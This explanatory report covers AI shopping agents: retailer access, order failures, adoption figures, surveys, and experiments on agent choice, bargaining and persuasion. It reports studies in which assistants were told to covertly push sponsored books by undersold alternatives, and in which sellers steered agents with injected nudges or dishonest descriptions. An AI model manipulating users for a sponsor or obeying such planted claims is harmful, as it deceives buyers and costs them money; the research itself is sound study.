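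Forestell, a Visa executive, expected most buyers to approve each purchase from a notification at first. But he asked the Los Angeles Times to imagine doing that a thousand times, until the agent asks, "Do you want me to just not check?" He suggested that buyers may give up approval once they trust the agent. They would then rely on limits set in advance, as Shop's users do when they turn on "Pay without approval".

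Meta introduced Muse, an assistant that shops and runs other errands, on 8 September 2026. Xataka's *Instinct y Muse prometían acceder a las tiendas y comprar por nosotros* lists Walmart, Best Buy, Sephora and Gap among its retail partners, and Muse can also buy from stores that use Shopify's payment service. *Shopify ouvre son checkout aux agents IA dans le navigateur* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the user confirms each order. Reports of Muse acting without a user's consent are unverified.

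More options arrived before the Christmas shopping season. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) describes a ChatGPT wallet for purchases through retailers' checkouts and a Walmart setting that caps an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. A $50 cap covers most grocery top-ups but not a television, so the shopper would have to approve it or raise the cap.

### Which stores let agents in

A buyer's permission doesn't oblige a store to deal with an agent. Stores' rules vary widely, and some stores treat agents that browse differently from agents that buy. The examples below come from NDTV Profit, Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

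| Store's approach | Examples | Result for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Lets at least some agents buy | QVC, Walmart, Sephora, Shopify stores | The agent can finish the purchase, sometimes only if its maker has a deal with the store |
| Lets agents browse but not buy | Gap, Coach | The agent can shortlist a product, but the buyer has to pay |
| Restricts or bans outside agents | Amazon, eBay, Kohl's, United Airlines | The agent may be unable to search the store or buy from it |
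| Blocks some agents by accident | Target, Walmart, Zillow | The agent fails partway through, even though the company meant to allow it |

These categories overlap. Walmart works with Muse, but its bot checks have interrupted Muse's shopping sessions. Gap is also a Muse partner, yet a review by the digital-identity company Billions Network found that Gap let agents browse but not check out. A store may give one company's agent access that it refuses to others.

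A store that accepts an outside agent may not let it handle the whole purchase. If a shopper picks a Walmart product in Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket. Tapestry, which owns Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but does not let agents use its own checkout.

McSaveney (2026) reports in *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* that Shopify turned on agent ordering without requiring any action from merchants, and that its documentation doesn't describe a way to turn it off. A small store can therefore receive orders from agents without having decided to accept them.

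Amazon, by contrast, asked Meta to remove it from Muse entirely, then blocked the agent in September 2026, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop (2026), *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported the block on 20 September). Users who tried to buy through Muse saw a message describing it as an "unauthorized AI agent" (quoted in Entrepreneur, *Meta's AI Agent Tried to Shop on Amazon. Amazon Wasn't Having It*). Amazon also complained that Muse did not properly identify itself as AI. Amazon is in a separate legal dispute with the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent.

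Amazon has a commercial reason to keep agents out as well. Sellers pay it to place their products higher in search results, and The Daily Upside reports expected advertising sales of nearly $84 billion for 2026. A shopper whose agent goes straight to a product may never see those advertisements. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant and a feature called Buy for Me, which buys products from other companies' websites.

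Amazon's security concerns may still be genuine, since an agent with access to a customer's account can do more damage than one that reads public prices. But its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that Amazon could work with outside agents on suitable commercial terms, so both security and money probably matter to the company. The dispute fits Rothschild's warning about platforms that block outside agents.

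### What a blocked agent leaves out

Suppose the best television costs $640 at a store where the buyer's agent can make purchases and $590 at one where it can't. If the agent can still browse the second store, it can report the lower price and let the buyer place the order. If it can't, it may recommend the $640 television as the cheapest it found. The buyer then overpays by $50 and can't tell from the recommendation. Emily Pfeiffer, an analyst at the research company Forrester, says in etailment that people who shop through agents don't see every available option because the agents can't reach some websites.

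Blocking weakens the economic case for agents, which relies on comparing many sellers. It also makes a buyer's options depend on which companies have made deals. Xataka reports that Billions Network looked at 51 large American retailers and found none that offered a verified agent an alternative way to complete a purchase. The company has an interest in this result because its business is proving identity online. Still, a buyer may need one agent for Walmart and another for Amazon, and neither would compare the two.

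Agents may lose access to independent information too. Many websites use Cloudflare to control automated visitors. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked agents from pages that carry advertisements on new sites, although Engadget notes that site owners can change this. Product reviews often appear on such pages, and an agent that can read a manufacturer's description but not an independent review is less likely to discover a product's faults.

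Human shoppers don't check every store either. Most have favourites, and few open 20 websites to buy a kettle. If someone normally shops only on Amazon, an agent that can't access Amazon may show them unfamiliar stores but miss the one with the product they would have bought. The agent could make this much less harmful by listing the stores it couldn't check.

### Failed orders

Maia Bittner, who runs product development at the financial technology company Imprint, asked Muse to buy windscreen wipers from AutoZone, an American car-parts chain. About 17 hours later, Muse told her that AutoZone had cancelled the order because of an unspecified error, and suggested that she order the wipers from Amazon herself. CNBC reported the case, and etailment retold it.

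It isn't clear whether Muse or AutoZone caused the error, but Bittner had to start again after most of a day had passed. Someone who places an order in person will often see an error message at once and can try another card or another store. With an agent, the buyer may assume the job is done and learn otherwise only when the agent reports back.

An agent can also complete an order but buy the wrong product. In a Visa test of 22 models, shopping agents failed in about 43% of runs, and more than half of those failures involved products that didn't meet the customer's requirements.

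Better connections between agents and stores should prevent some failures but not others. Shopify compared its browser tools with an agent that reads the page and clicks through it as a person would. Both methods used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol for ten checkout tasks in two test shops. Search Engine Journal gives these results:

| | Shopify's tools | Reading and clicking |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 60 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
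| Time per attempt | 10.3 seconds | 27.4 seconds |

Shopify's tools also cost 58% less per attempt. The company ran the test on its own product, and one total in its published account doesn't match the number of attempts. More importantly, the tasks tested whether agents could get through a checkout, and a tool that enters an address correctly doesn't stop an agent from ordering the wrong product.

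### How many purchases agents complete

The most widely repeated estimate comes from the consulting firm Bain & Company. NDTV Profit reports the estimate as 0.4% of transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value for purchases led by agents, while etailment gives the 0.4% as a share of online transactions. If the 0.4% and 0.2% cover the same set of transactions, the average agent purchase is worth half as much as the average purchase overall, which would make sense if people mostly trusted agents with cheaper things.

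Neither report explains what counts as led by an agent, and the definition makes a large difference. In another analysis, Bain included any transaction that an agent starts, influences or completes. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) used that definition when it reported Bain's forecast that agents would account for $300 billion to $500 billion of American online sales by 2030, or 15% to 25% of the total. But Bain has also written that AI will be "completing up to a quarter of transactions" by 2030, which is a narrower claim. If a shopper asks ChatGPT about televisions and then buys one themselves on a store's website, the sale counts only under the broader definition.

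Estimates that count only completed purchases are far smaller. The research firm eMarketer expects American shoppers to spend $1.44 billion in 2026 on purchases that agents handle from start to finish, roughly 0.1% of American online retail, which exceeds $1 trillion a year. The forecast rises to $1.76 billion in 2028. Digiday gives the 2030 figure as $2.17 trillion, almost certainly a misprint for $2.17 billion, which is what growth of 11% a year would produce. With that correction, Bain's forecast for 2030 is at least 138 times eMarketer's. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what each forecast includes.

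The software company Salesforce, which sells AI agents to retailers, uses another broad measure. It estimates that AI and agents could influence $75.8 billion of sales worldwide in the week around Black Friday 2026, or 21% of that week's total. That percentage is about 100 times Bain's 0.2% share of transaction value. The comparison is rough because Salesforce's figure covers one unusual week, but the gap suggests that AI-influenced sales are a very poor measure of how often agents pay.

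PYMNTS, a news and research company that covers payments, found a similar difference between using AI for help with shopping and having it make the purchase. About 61 million American consumers start their shopping research with AI, yet 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's own website. Amazon blocks outside agents, so those shoppers most likely took the AI's advice and paid without the agent.

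Stores often can't measure either kind of purchase accurately. In PYMNTS's *The Agent Advantage*, no merchant that sells through its own site or app could consistently trace visits from AI services to completed sales. About half could identify some visits that came from AI. Another 37% lost track of those visitors before they bought anything, and 12% couldn't distinguish agents from people at all. An agent that uses an ordinary web browser may therefore appear in a store's records as a human customer, so the published shares could be too low. Even so, agent purchases are probably still uncommon.

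### What people say they would allow

Consumer surveys give very different answers about how many people would let an agent buy for them, and their questions also differed. *Agentic Commerce*, from the consulting firm BCG, surveyed 2,500 Americans. Okta, which sells identity and login software, asked about purchases without review in its 2026 survey, as reported by Digiday. Thoughtworks' *Agentic commerce*, produced with the payments company Stripe, used a YouGov survey of more than 1,500 consumers in Australia and New Zealand. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales* gives another figure.

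| Survey | What people would let an agent do | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| BCG | Shop entirely on their behalf in at least one product category | 42% |
| Okta | Complete a purchase without their reviewing it first | 31% |
| Thoughtworks and Stripe | Buy on their behalf | 22% |
| PYMNTS | Make a purchase on its own | 6% |

Someone who would let an agent reorder batteries but nothing else could answer yes in the BCG survey and no in the PYMNTS survey. The surveys also covered different countries and groups of people, so the range from 6% to 42% does not show that opinion has changed. Across the surveys, people were more comfortable with getting help than with handing over payment. In the Thoughtworks survey, 81% had used AI tools for online shopping and 41% were comfortable letting AI select products, compared with the 22% who would let it buy. More than half of the consumers in the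 PYMNTS survey would let an agent search and compare.

People make a similar distinction for credit. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Giving AI Credit*, produced with the payments company Thredd, surveyed 2,304 American consumers between 24 August and 2 September 2026. While 63% would let an agent compare credit offers, only 49% would let one complete and submit an application, subject to their final approval. The 49% had therefore agreed to hand over the paperwork, but not necessarily the decision to borrow.

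Among Generation Z respondents, 63% were willing to let an agent submit an application, compared with 30% of baby boomers and older people. Nearly eight in ten respondents considered it very important or essential for the agent to explain its choice in plain language. Borrowers apparently still want the kind of explanation a good loan officer gives, even if they don't need it to come from a person.

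PSE Consulting, which advises payment companies, studied people who already use AI to shop, through more than 4,250 interviews in Britain, the United States, France and Germany (Vorniceanu, 2026). When choosing among an AI system's recommendations, 32% said price was their main consideration, while 14% took the top recommendation. Most of these shoppers apparently still make the final choice, but from the AI system's shortlist.

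In the same interviews, 74% of the shoppers preferred an independent assistant, and only 10% wanted one built into a single retail, travel or delivery platform. But 43% were content with a free assistant whose advice advertisers influence, compared with 27% who would rather pay for an impartial one. Shahidi and colleagues expected advertising to fund agents in much this way.

These answers are weak evidence of what people will do. Respondents can agree without committing to anything or picturing a particular store, price or mistake. Those who say yes may hesitate when an agent is about to spend $640, and a friend's agent finding a bargain may persuade some who say no. If agents lead only 0.4% of purchases, few respondents can have much experience to draw on.

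The sponsors also have a commercial interest in the results. Stripe processes online payments, and Thredd sells card-processing technology to banks and financial technology companies, so both could gain if customers demand agents. Okta may benefit from worry about unsupervised agents, because it sells software that controls access. These interests don't make any of the figures false, but a sponsor can choose which questions to ask and which answers to publicise, and a small change in wording can turn a minority into a majority.

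Okta found that 62% of early adopters would let an agent buy something without checking, twice the share of consumers overall. They may have come to trust agents by using them, as Forestell predicts, or they may have been more trusting to begin with. Researchers would have to ask the same people before and after they used an agent to separate these explanations. Shopify could provide a more direct measure by publishing how many Shop users turn on "Pay without approval", what budgets they set and how many later turn it off.

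## Controlled tests of how shopping agents choose

A store's records can show that an agent bought the television at the top of the page, but not why. The television may also have been the cheapest or had the best reviews. To separate these explanations, researchers build a mock shop and vary its features. Suppose an agent buys a lamp in 10% of trials when it is in the bottom row and in 30% when it is in the top row. If the two sets of trials otherwise differ only by chance, the position caused the change.

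In these tests, agents usually respond to large differences in price and rating. But a product's position, labels and wording also affect their choices, sometimes more than a large discount would. These effects vary widely between models.

In mock shops, the agent usually sees a few products and knows nothing about the buyer, and nobody uses or returns the purchase. Real sellers would change their prices and listings once they saw what agents bought. The tests therefore can't show how much money real buyers lose, especially while agents complete so few purchases.

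### Eight products on one page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop called ACES for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* Each page shows eight products in two rows of four, based on real Amazon listings. The agent receives a screenshot and a request to choose something good for a typical person, then puts one product in the cart. It can't open individual product pages, so the test covers little beyond the choice itself. The researchers used eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines.

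Some of the tests had a right answer. When told to keep to a budget, colour or brand, the newest models almost always did. In other tests, the agents chose among eight products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or slightly better rated. An agent choosing at random would miss the best one 87.5% of the time. The table shows how often each model missed it.

| Model | One product 1% cheaper | One product 10% cheaper | One product rated 0.1 stars higher |
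|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Missing a 1% discount on a $640 television costs the buyer $6.40, and missing a 10% discount costs $64. In some failures, the agent didn't notice the price difference. In others, it identified the cheapest product but bought another, sometimes explaining that it had picked the standard price. A buyer who read that explanation could catch the mistake.

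Most shopping has no single right answer, so the researchers also recorded what three of the models bought from ordinary listings. They ran 1,000 trials for each kind of product and shuffled the listings' positions each time. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a Fitbit Inspire in 45% of the fitness-watch trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in about 25%. Some stapler brands, including Amazon Basics and Arrow, got no sales, though a thousand human shoppers would probably have bought at least a few of them. If many shoppers used the same agent, a brand it never picked could lose all of those customers.

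### What a place on the page is worth

Allouah and colleagues next varied everything at once. They made 500 versions of the page for each kind of product, with random positions and labels and small random changes to prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. From the agents' choices, they estimated a score for each product:

score = position + labels + *a* × ln(price) + *b* × rating + *c* × ln(number of reviews) + the product's own appeal

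The chance that the agent picks a product is *e*^score for that product, divided by the sum of *e*^score for all eight products. Economists call this a conditional logit model and also use it to study human shoppers.

For example, an "Overall Pick" label, which marks a product the shop recommends, adds 1.06 to the product's score when Claude Sonnet 4 is the shopping agent. This multiplies the product's odds of being picked by *e*^1.06, or about 2.9, so a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) rises to 24%.

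If all eight products were identical and position didn't matter, each would get 12.5% of the sales. The estimated position effects instead imply these shares:

| Place on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, second | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, third | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, fourth | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, first | 3% | 13% | 9% |
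| Bottom row, second | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, third | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, fourth | 5% | 4% | 12% |

All three models favour the top row, but only GPT-4.1 strongly favours the top left corner. In theory, a store and its suppliers can each exploit an agent's bias, but this is harder when shoppers' agents use different models, unless the store knows which model each agent uses. Stores increasingly ask agents to identify themselves, which would let a store arrange the page to suit each one.

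Labels and ratings also mattered. The next table shows what happens to a product that an agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Advertisers usually pay for a better position as well as getting the "Sponsored" label, so the label's effect alone doesn't show whether advertising to agents backfires. Combined, the label and position estimates imply that a sponsored product that moves from the bottom row to the top has about three times its original odds of being chosen under Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.2 times under GPT-4.1, while the odds barely change under Gemini 2.5 Flash.

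A seller in a better position can also charge more. When the shopping agent was Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, a seller that moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise its price by only 17%.

Relying on an "Overall Pick" label is sensible if the store gives it to good products, but the agent can't check whether the store chose a product for its quality or for the profit it brings.

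Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Also telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but position still mattered. Position also mattered when the agents received a plain text list instead of a screenshot, so the bias doesn't come only from how the models read images. It could also affect agents that get product data directly from a store's software.

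### Rewriting a product description

Sellers can exploit an agent's habits without changing the product. Allouah and colleagues ran 200 trials with the original listings, then randomly picked one product that had sold at least once. They gave a second AI model the product's description and data on how well competing products had sold, and told it to make the description more appealing to the shopping agent without inventing features. They then repeated the same 200 trials with the new description.

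The rewrites raised the product's share of sales by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most had no clear effect, but in six of the 24 combinations of product and model, the gain was between 9 and 24 points. One mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer.

These gains don't necessarily mean that buyers got worse products, because a clearer description can help an agent notice a useful feature. Only one of the eight sellers changed its description. If all eight did, some of the gains might cancel out, although each seller would still have a reason to keep rewriting.

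Sellers may also have to start again when a model changes. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row, which shifted sales between products although no seller had done anything.

### How agents compare with people

People also favour prominent products and trust recommendations, so a biased agent could still choose as well as its user. ACES had no human shoppers for comparison, but Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave people and agents the same choices in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*.

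The agents visited a mock online store and opened pages for two products of the same kind, with similar prices and ratings, in separate browser tabs. In some trials, software between the store and the agent added a sentence to one page, such as a claim that the product was a best seller, that experts recommended it or that it was a limited edition. The researchers call these sentences nudges, meaning changes that steer a choice without removing any options. They tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials and asked 30 people to make 50 choices each.

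The table shows how much each feature changed the chance of choosing a product, in percentage points. A negative number means the feature made the choice less likely.

| Feature | People | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | 5.0 | 46.7 | 43.2 | 61.8 | 48.8 |
| Lower price | 9.4 | 32.5 | 32.4 | 24.5 | 33.8 |
| Nudge | 9.9 | 37.2 | 30.0 | 13.4 | 31.2 |
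| Viewed first | 4.0 | −9.2 | 7.7 | 16.7 | −2.0 |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more easily influenced than people in every respect they measured. Their results support this for ratings but not for nudges. In the trials that people also took, nine of the 17 models responded less to nudges than people did. Some models responded much more strongly when the two products had the same price and rating (GPT-4o's choices shifted by 62.1 points), but no people took part in that version. Following a recommendation is also a reasonable way to choose between two products that otherwise look equally good.

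Choosing the higher-rated product is also not necessarily a mistake. The agents knew nothing about the buyer, while the people could follow their own tastes. Because those tastes differ, the average effect of a rating across thirty people will be small, and one model choosing repeatedly will be more consistent. The study therefore shows that agents are more predictable than a group of people, but not that they choose worse.

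Predictable agents are easier to exploit. Many of the models seemed to prioritize ratings, then price, then whatever else distinguished the products. When ratings were equal, Llama 4 Maverick was 93.2 percentage points more likely to choose the cheaper product. A seller whose product matches its competitors on rating and price could therefore win sales with a single sentence. The most effective was a claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site, which an agent that reads only the store's page can't check. Cherep and colleagues point out that customer ratings are often a poor guide to objective quality.

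The agents' choices depended heavily on what they were told about the buyer. When the instructions said that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the nudges had almost no effect. When they said that the user valued them highly, the agents followed the nudges almost every time and largely ignored price and rating. If a buyer mentions one preference in passing, an agent may therefore choose almost entirely on that basis.

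Two of the models chose mainly by the order in which products were shown. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the first product, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the second. Both are small models that cost less to run. Companies that offer free shopping agents have a reason to use such models, so their users may get agents with stronger order biases.

### When sellers use agents too

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market in which every customer and business had an agent. The customers wanted a meal from a Mexican restaurant or a job done by a contractor. Their agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

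Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas, which costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. In the simulation, a meal that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price, or $22. If the agent pays $10 for one, the customer gains $12. But if the restaurant has no live music, the meal is worth nothing and the customer loses $10. In reality, the customer would still get a meal, so the scoring exaggerates the loss from a partly wrong choice.

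When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The leading models did worse with an ordinary search, for which they had to write their own queries, but they still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business that offered the right items. Talking to the sellers' agents had helped them learn about features such as live music.

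Buyers in this market did worse when the search returned more sellers, although economists expect agents to help buyers by comparing more of them. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, buyers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers had set GPT-5 to do very little reasoning, so it might have done better with its normal settings.

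Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however long the list was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but got no better results. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept poor offers because those came first.

Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely accepting the third. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first offer. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding quickly, but GPT-4.1 was only 4.5 times as likely to accept the first offer as the third when hiring a contractor.

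The paper also describes the result as an advantage for speed over quality, but the ratio compares earlier offers with later ones, not worse offers with better ones. If the offers were equally good, the buyer lost nothing by taking the first. The result shows that a seller could gain more from a faster agent than from a better product. This is surprising because an agent can wait much more easily than a person can. Developers could test a simple remedy by making the agent collect several offers before it can pay.

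GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no preference for businesses near the top of the search results, although both had favoured certain positions in ACES. Agents in ACES bought directly from the page, but here they could contact several businesses before choosing, so the order of the offers mattered more than the order of the list. Changing a store's design to remove one kind of bias might therefore introduce another.

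Bansal and colleagues also tested whether businesses could mislead the agents with dishonest descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely, while some other models, including GPT-4o, were much easier to manipulate.

### Whether newer models choose better

Most of the models in these experiments came out in 2024 or 2025. By late 2026, companies were running commerce tests on newer ones, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so figures from the older models are a poor guide to what a current agent would do in the same mock shop.

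Earlier upgrades had mixed effects. The rate at which Claude Sonnet missed a 1% discount fell from 63.7% in version 3.5 to 0.5% in version 4. Its rate of missing a slightly better rating fell to 6.7% in version 3.7, then rose to 28.7% in version 4.

Models that reason at length before answering differ in how much the order of products affects their choices. ACES excluded these models because they were slow, but Cherep and colleagues tested several. When both products had the same price and rating, GPT-5 and o3 showed almost no preference for either position. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 47.4 points less likely to choose the product shown first. A company that switches its shopping agent to a new model would have to test the agent again, even if it had done well with the old one.

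### Whether the agent asks the right questions

The experiments so far gave agents either a complete request or no particular requirements. Real buyers often start with a vague idea and realise what they need as they talk. The Visa Agentic Commerce Benchmark, which Visa released on 5 November 2026, tests whether an agent can find out what the customer needs before it decides.

In one task, a customer asks for help choosing a television. They mention a brand that a relative recommended but don't volunteer their budget, the video formats they need or their plans to play games. To pass, the agent must discover every requirement through conversation, then either choose a suitable television or correctly conclude that none is good enough.

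Visa tested 22 models from 12 developers on 15 tasks, with three attempts at each. Its announcement does not name the models. The results were:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attempts passed by all models together | 57.2% |
| Attempts passed by the best models | 82.2% |
| Attempts passed by the worst model | 28.9% |
| Cases in which a model passed all three attempts at a task | 34.2% |
| Failed attempts that still ended in a purchase | 54% |

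The models made 990 attempts (22 × 15 × 3) and failed 42.8% of them, or about 424. About 54% of the failures ended in a purchase, which is about 229 purchases, or 23% of all attempts. The remaining failures, about 20% of all attempts, ended without a purchase. The agent did not necessarily buy the wrong product each time, because buying without discovering every requirement also counted as a failure. But a customer who knew that the agent had found the right product by luck would still be worried.

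The models passed all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time, which shows how inconsistent they were. If each model either always passed or always failed a given task, this rate would equal the overall pass rate of 57.2%. If every attempt were independent and had a 57.2% chance of success, it would be about 19% (0.572³). The actual rate lies between the two, so some models were better at some tasks, but chance also played a large part. A buyer who trusts an agent because it chose well once may get a worse choice from the same request next time.

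The five models that discovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of their attempts, compared with 44.4% for the five that discovered the fewest. The scoring explains at least part of this gap, because an agent can't pass without discovering every requirement. The gap by price was smaller, with the five most expensive models passing 67.1% of their attempts and the five cheapest passing 50.2%.

Visa's Taiwanese announcement gave slightly different results, including an overall pass rate of 56.6%, according to 聯合新聞網's *Visa 首創「AI 智慧購物評測」 測試通過率平均僅有五成*. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

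Visa sells services for purchases made by agents, so it benefits when people trust those agents. Publishing a high failure rate could reduce that trust, but it could also help Visa sell safeguards. More importantly for buyers, the benchmark does not yet cover checkout, payment or placing the order, so an agent that chooses the right television could still fail at one of those stages. Visa says it plans to test them later.

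Agents also struggle with work on the seller's side. Alibaba.com, an online marketplace for businesses, tested 13 models on 107 real merchant tasks, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Test Shows Where AI Agents Break Down*. The best, Claude Opus 5, completed 61.7%. The agents had trouble with return disputes, multi-stage shipping routes, and landed costs (the full cost of getting goods to the buyer, including transport and import duties).

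This score is lower than the 82.2% that the best models achieved in Visa's test, but merchant tasks require different skills, so the comparison doesn't show that buying is easier for agents than selling. Both tests suggest that agents lose track of details they have to collect over many steps. A merchant that lets an agent settle return disputes would also automate the review step, where a customer most needs someone to notice that an earlier decision was wrong.

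### An assistant that works for the seller

In the tests above, the agents were trying to choose well for the buyer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied what happens when a company tells an assistant to promote particular products but people still make the final choice.

The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to an assistant that ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. The researchers randomly designated one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

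Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored, averaged over all participants. Participants who reported no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
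| Assistant listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant did the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant tried to persuade people without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first had little effect on either the search page or the assistant, but persuasion had a large effect. Only 22.3% of people whose assistant openly promoted the books noticed any bias, compared with 14.6% when the assistant tried to hide the bias. The results did not differ clearly between the five models.

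The assistants praised sponsored books and tailored the recommendation to the reader. They also undersold other books by adding warnings or describing them in a few flat sentences. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant had undersold the alternatives. The researchers didn't control which tactics the assistant used, so they can't be sure that the underselling caused the choice. If it did, checking the advertised product's description for false claims would miss much of the problem.

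Labels and warnings reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. This comparison is also less reliable than the others because the researchers tested the labelled version in February 2026 and the unlabelled one in January. More than half of the people who knew the assistant would promote certain books still chose one of them. The shopping agents in ACES became less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" label, but in that test the label was the only sign of advertising, and nobody was arguing for the product.

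The participants may not have lost much, since the sponsored books came from the same search results as the others and a person could easily enjoy either. To see how much people valued their choice, the researchers offered them $1 in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion had created real interest. But most people in every group preferred $1 to a book, even though the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, so few of them can have cared much about their choice. People might resist more when choosing a $640 television or a mortgage, but a company would also have more to gain from persuading them.

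When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, but barely changed among those who had used the search page. Some people therefore objected once they knew. Asking them to approve the purchase beforehand would not have helped, because they had chosen the book themselves and had no reason to suspect that the assistant had undersold the others.

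## Experiments in which agents bargain with each other

A shop shows its price to everyone, but people who bargain each have a limit that they keep to themselves. Suppose the owner of a used lamp would accept as little as $40 and a buyer would pay as much as $60. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. Economists call the $20 gap the surplus, and the price determines how the two sides divide it:

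seller's gain = price − $40

buyer's gain = $60 − price

At $50, each side gains $10. If the buyer's agent bargains badly and pays $57, the buyer gains only $3 and the seller gains $17. The agent has cost the buyer $7, but the buyer still pays less than $60 and has no obvious reason to complain. In the mock shops, a buyer could find the better product by looking at the page, but here nobody offered the lamp at $50, so only someone who knew the seller's limit could tell that a lower price was possible.

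### A market for employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is unusual because its agents traded real goods. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the market among its own staff in San Francisco for one week in December 2025. Sixty-nine employees volunteered, and each received a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the company's messaging system, without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

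Anthropic ran three other copies of the market, in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four markets, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The participants didn't know that the models differed. The table shows what changed when a person had Opus instead of Haiku.

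| Outcome | Effect of having Opus |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher, possibly by chance |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |

The median price was $12, so a couple of dollars mattered. Some gaps were much larger. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while Haiku sold the same stone for $35 after asking for less and letting a buyer negotiate it down. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

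Participants didn't seem to notice a difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 was even-handed and each end of the scale meant that one side had lost out. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Deals that seemed unfair in opposite directions could also average about 4, so these scores are weak evidence that each deal seemed fair. The rankings are more useful, because 28 people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and ranked what they had bought and sold in each. Seventeen preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. If people had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. With only 28 people, the comparison could have missed a moderate preference. But these people saw the results side by side, which an ordinary user never would.

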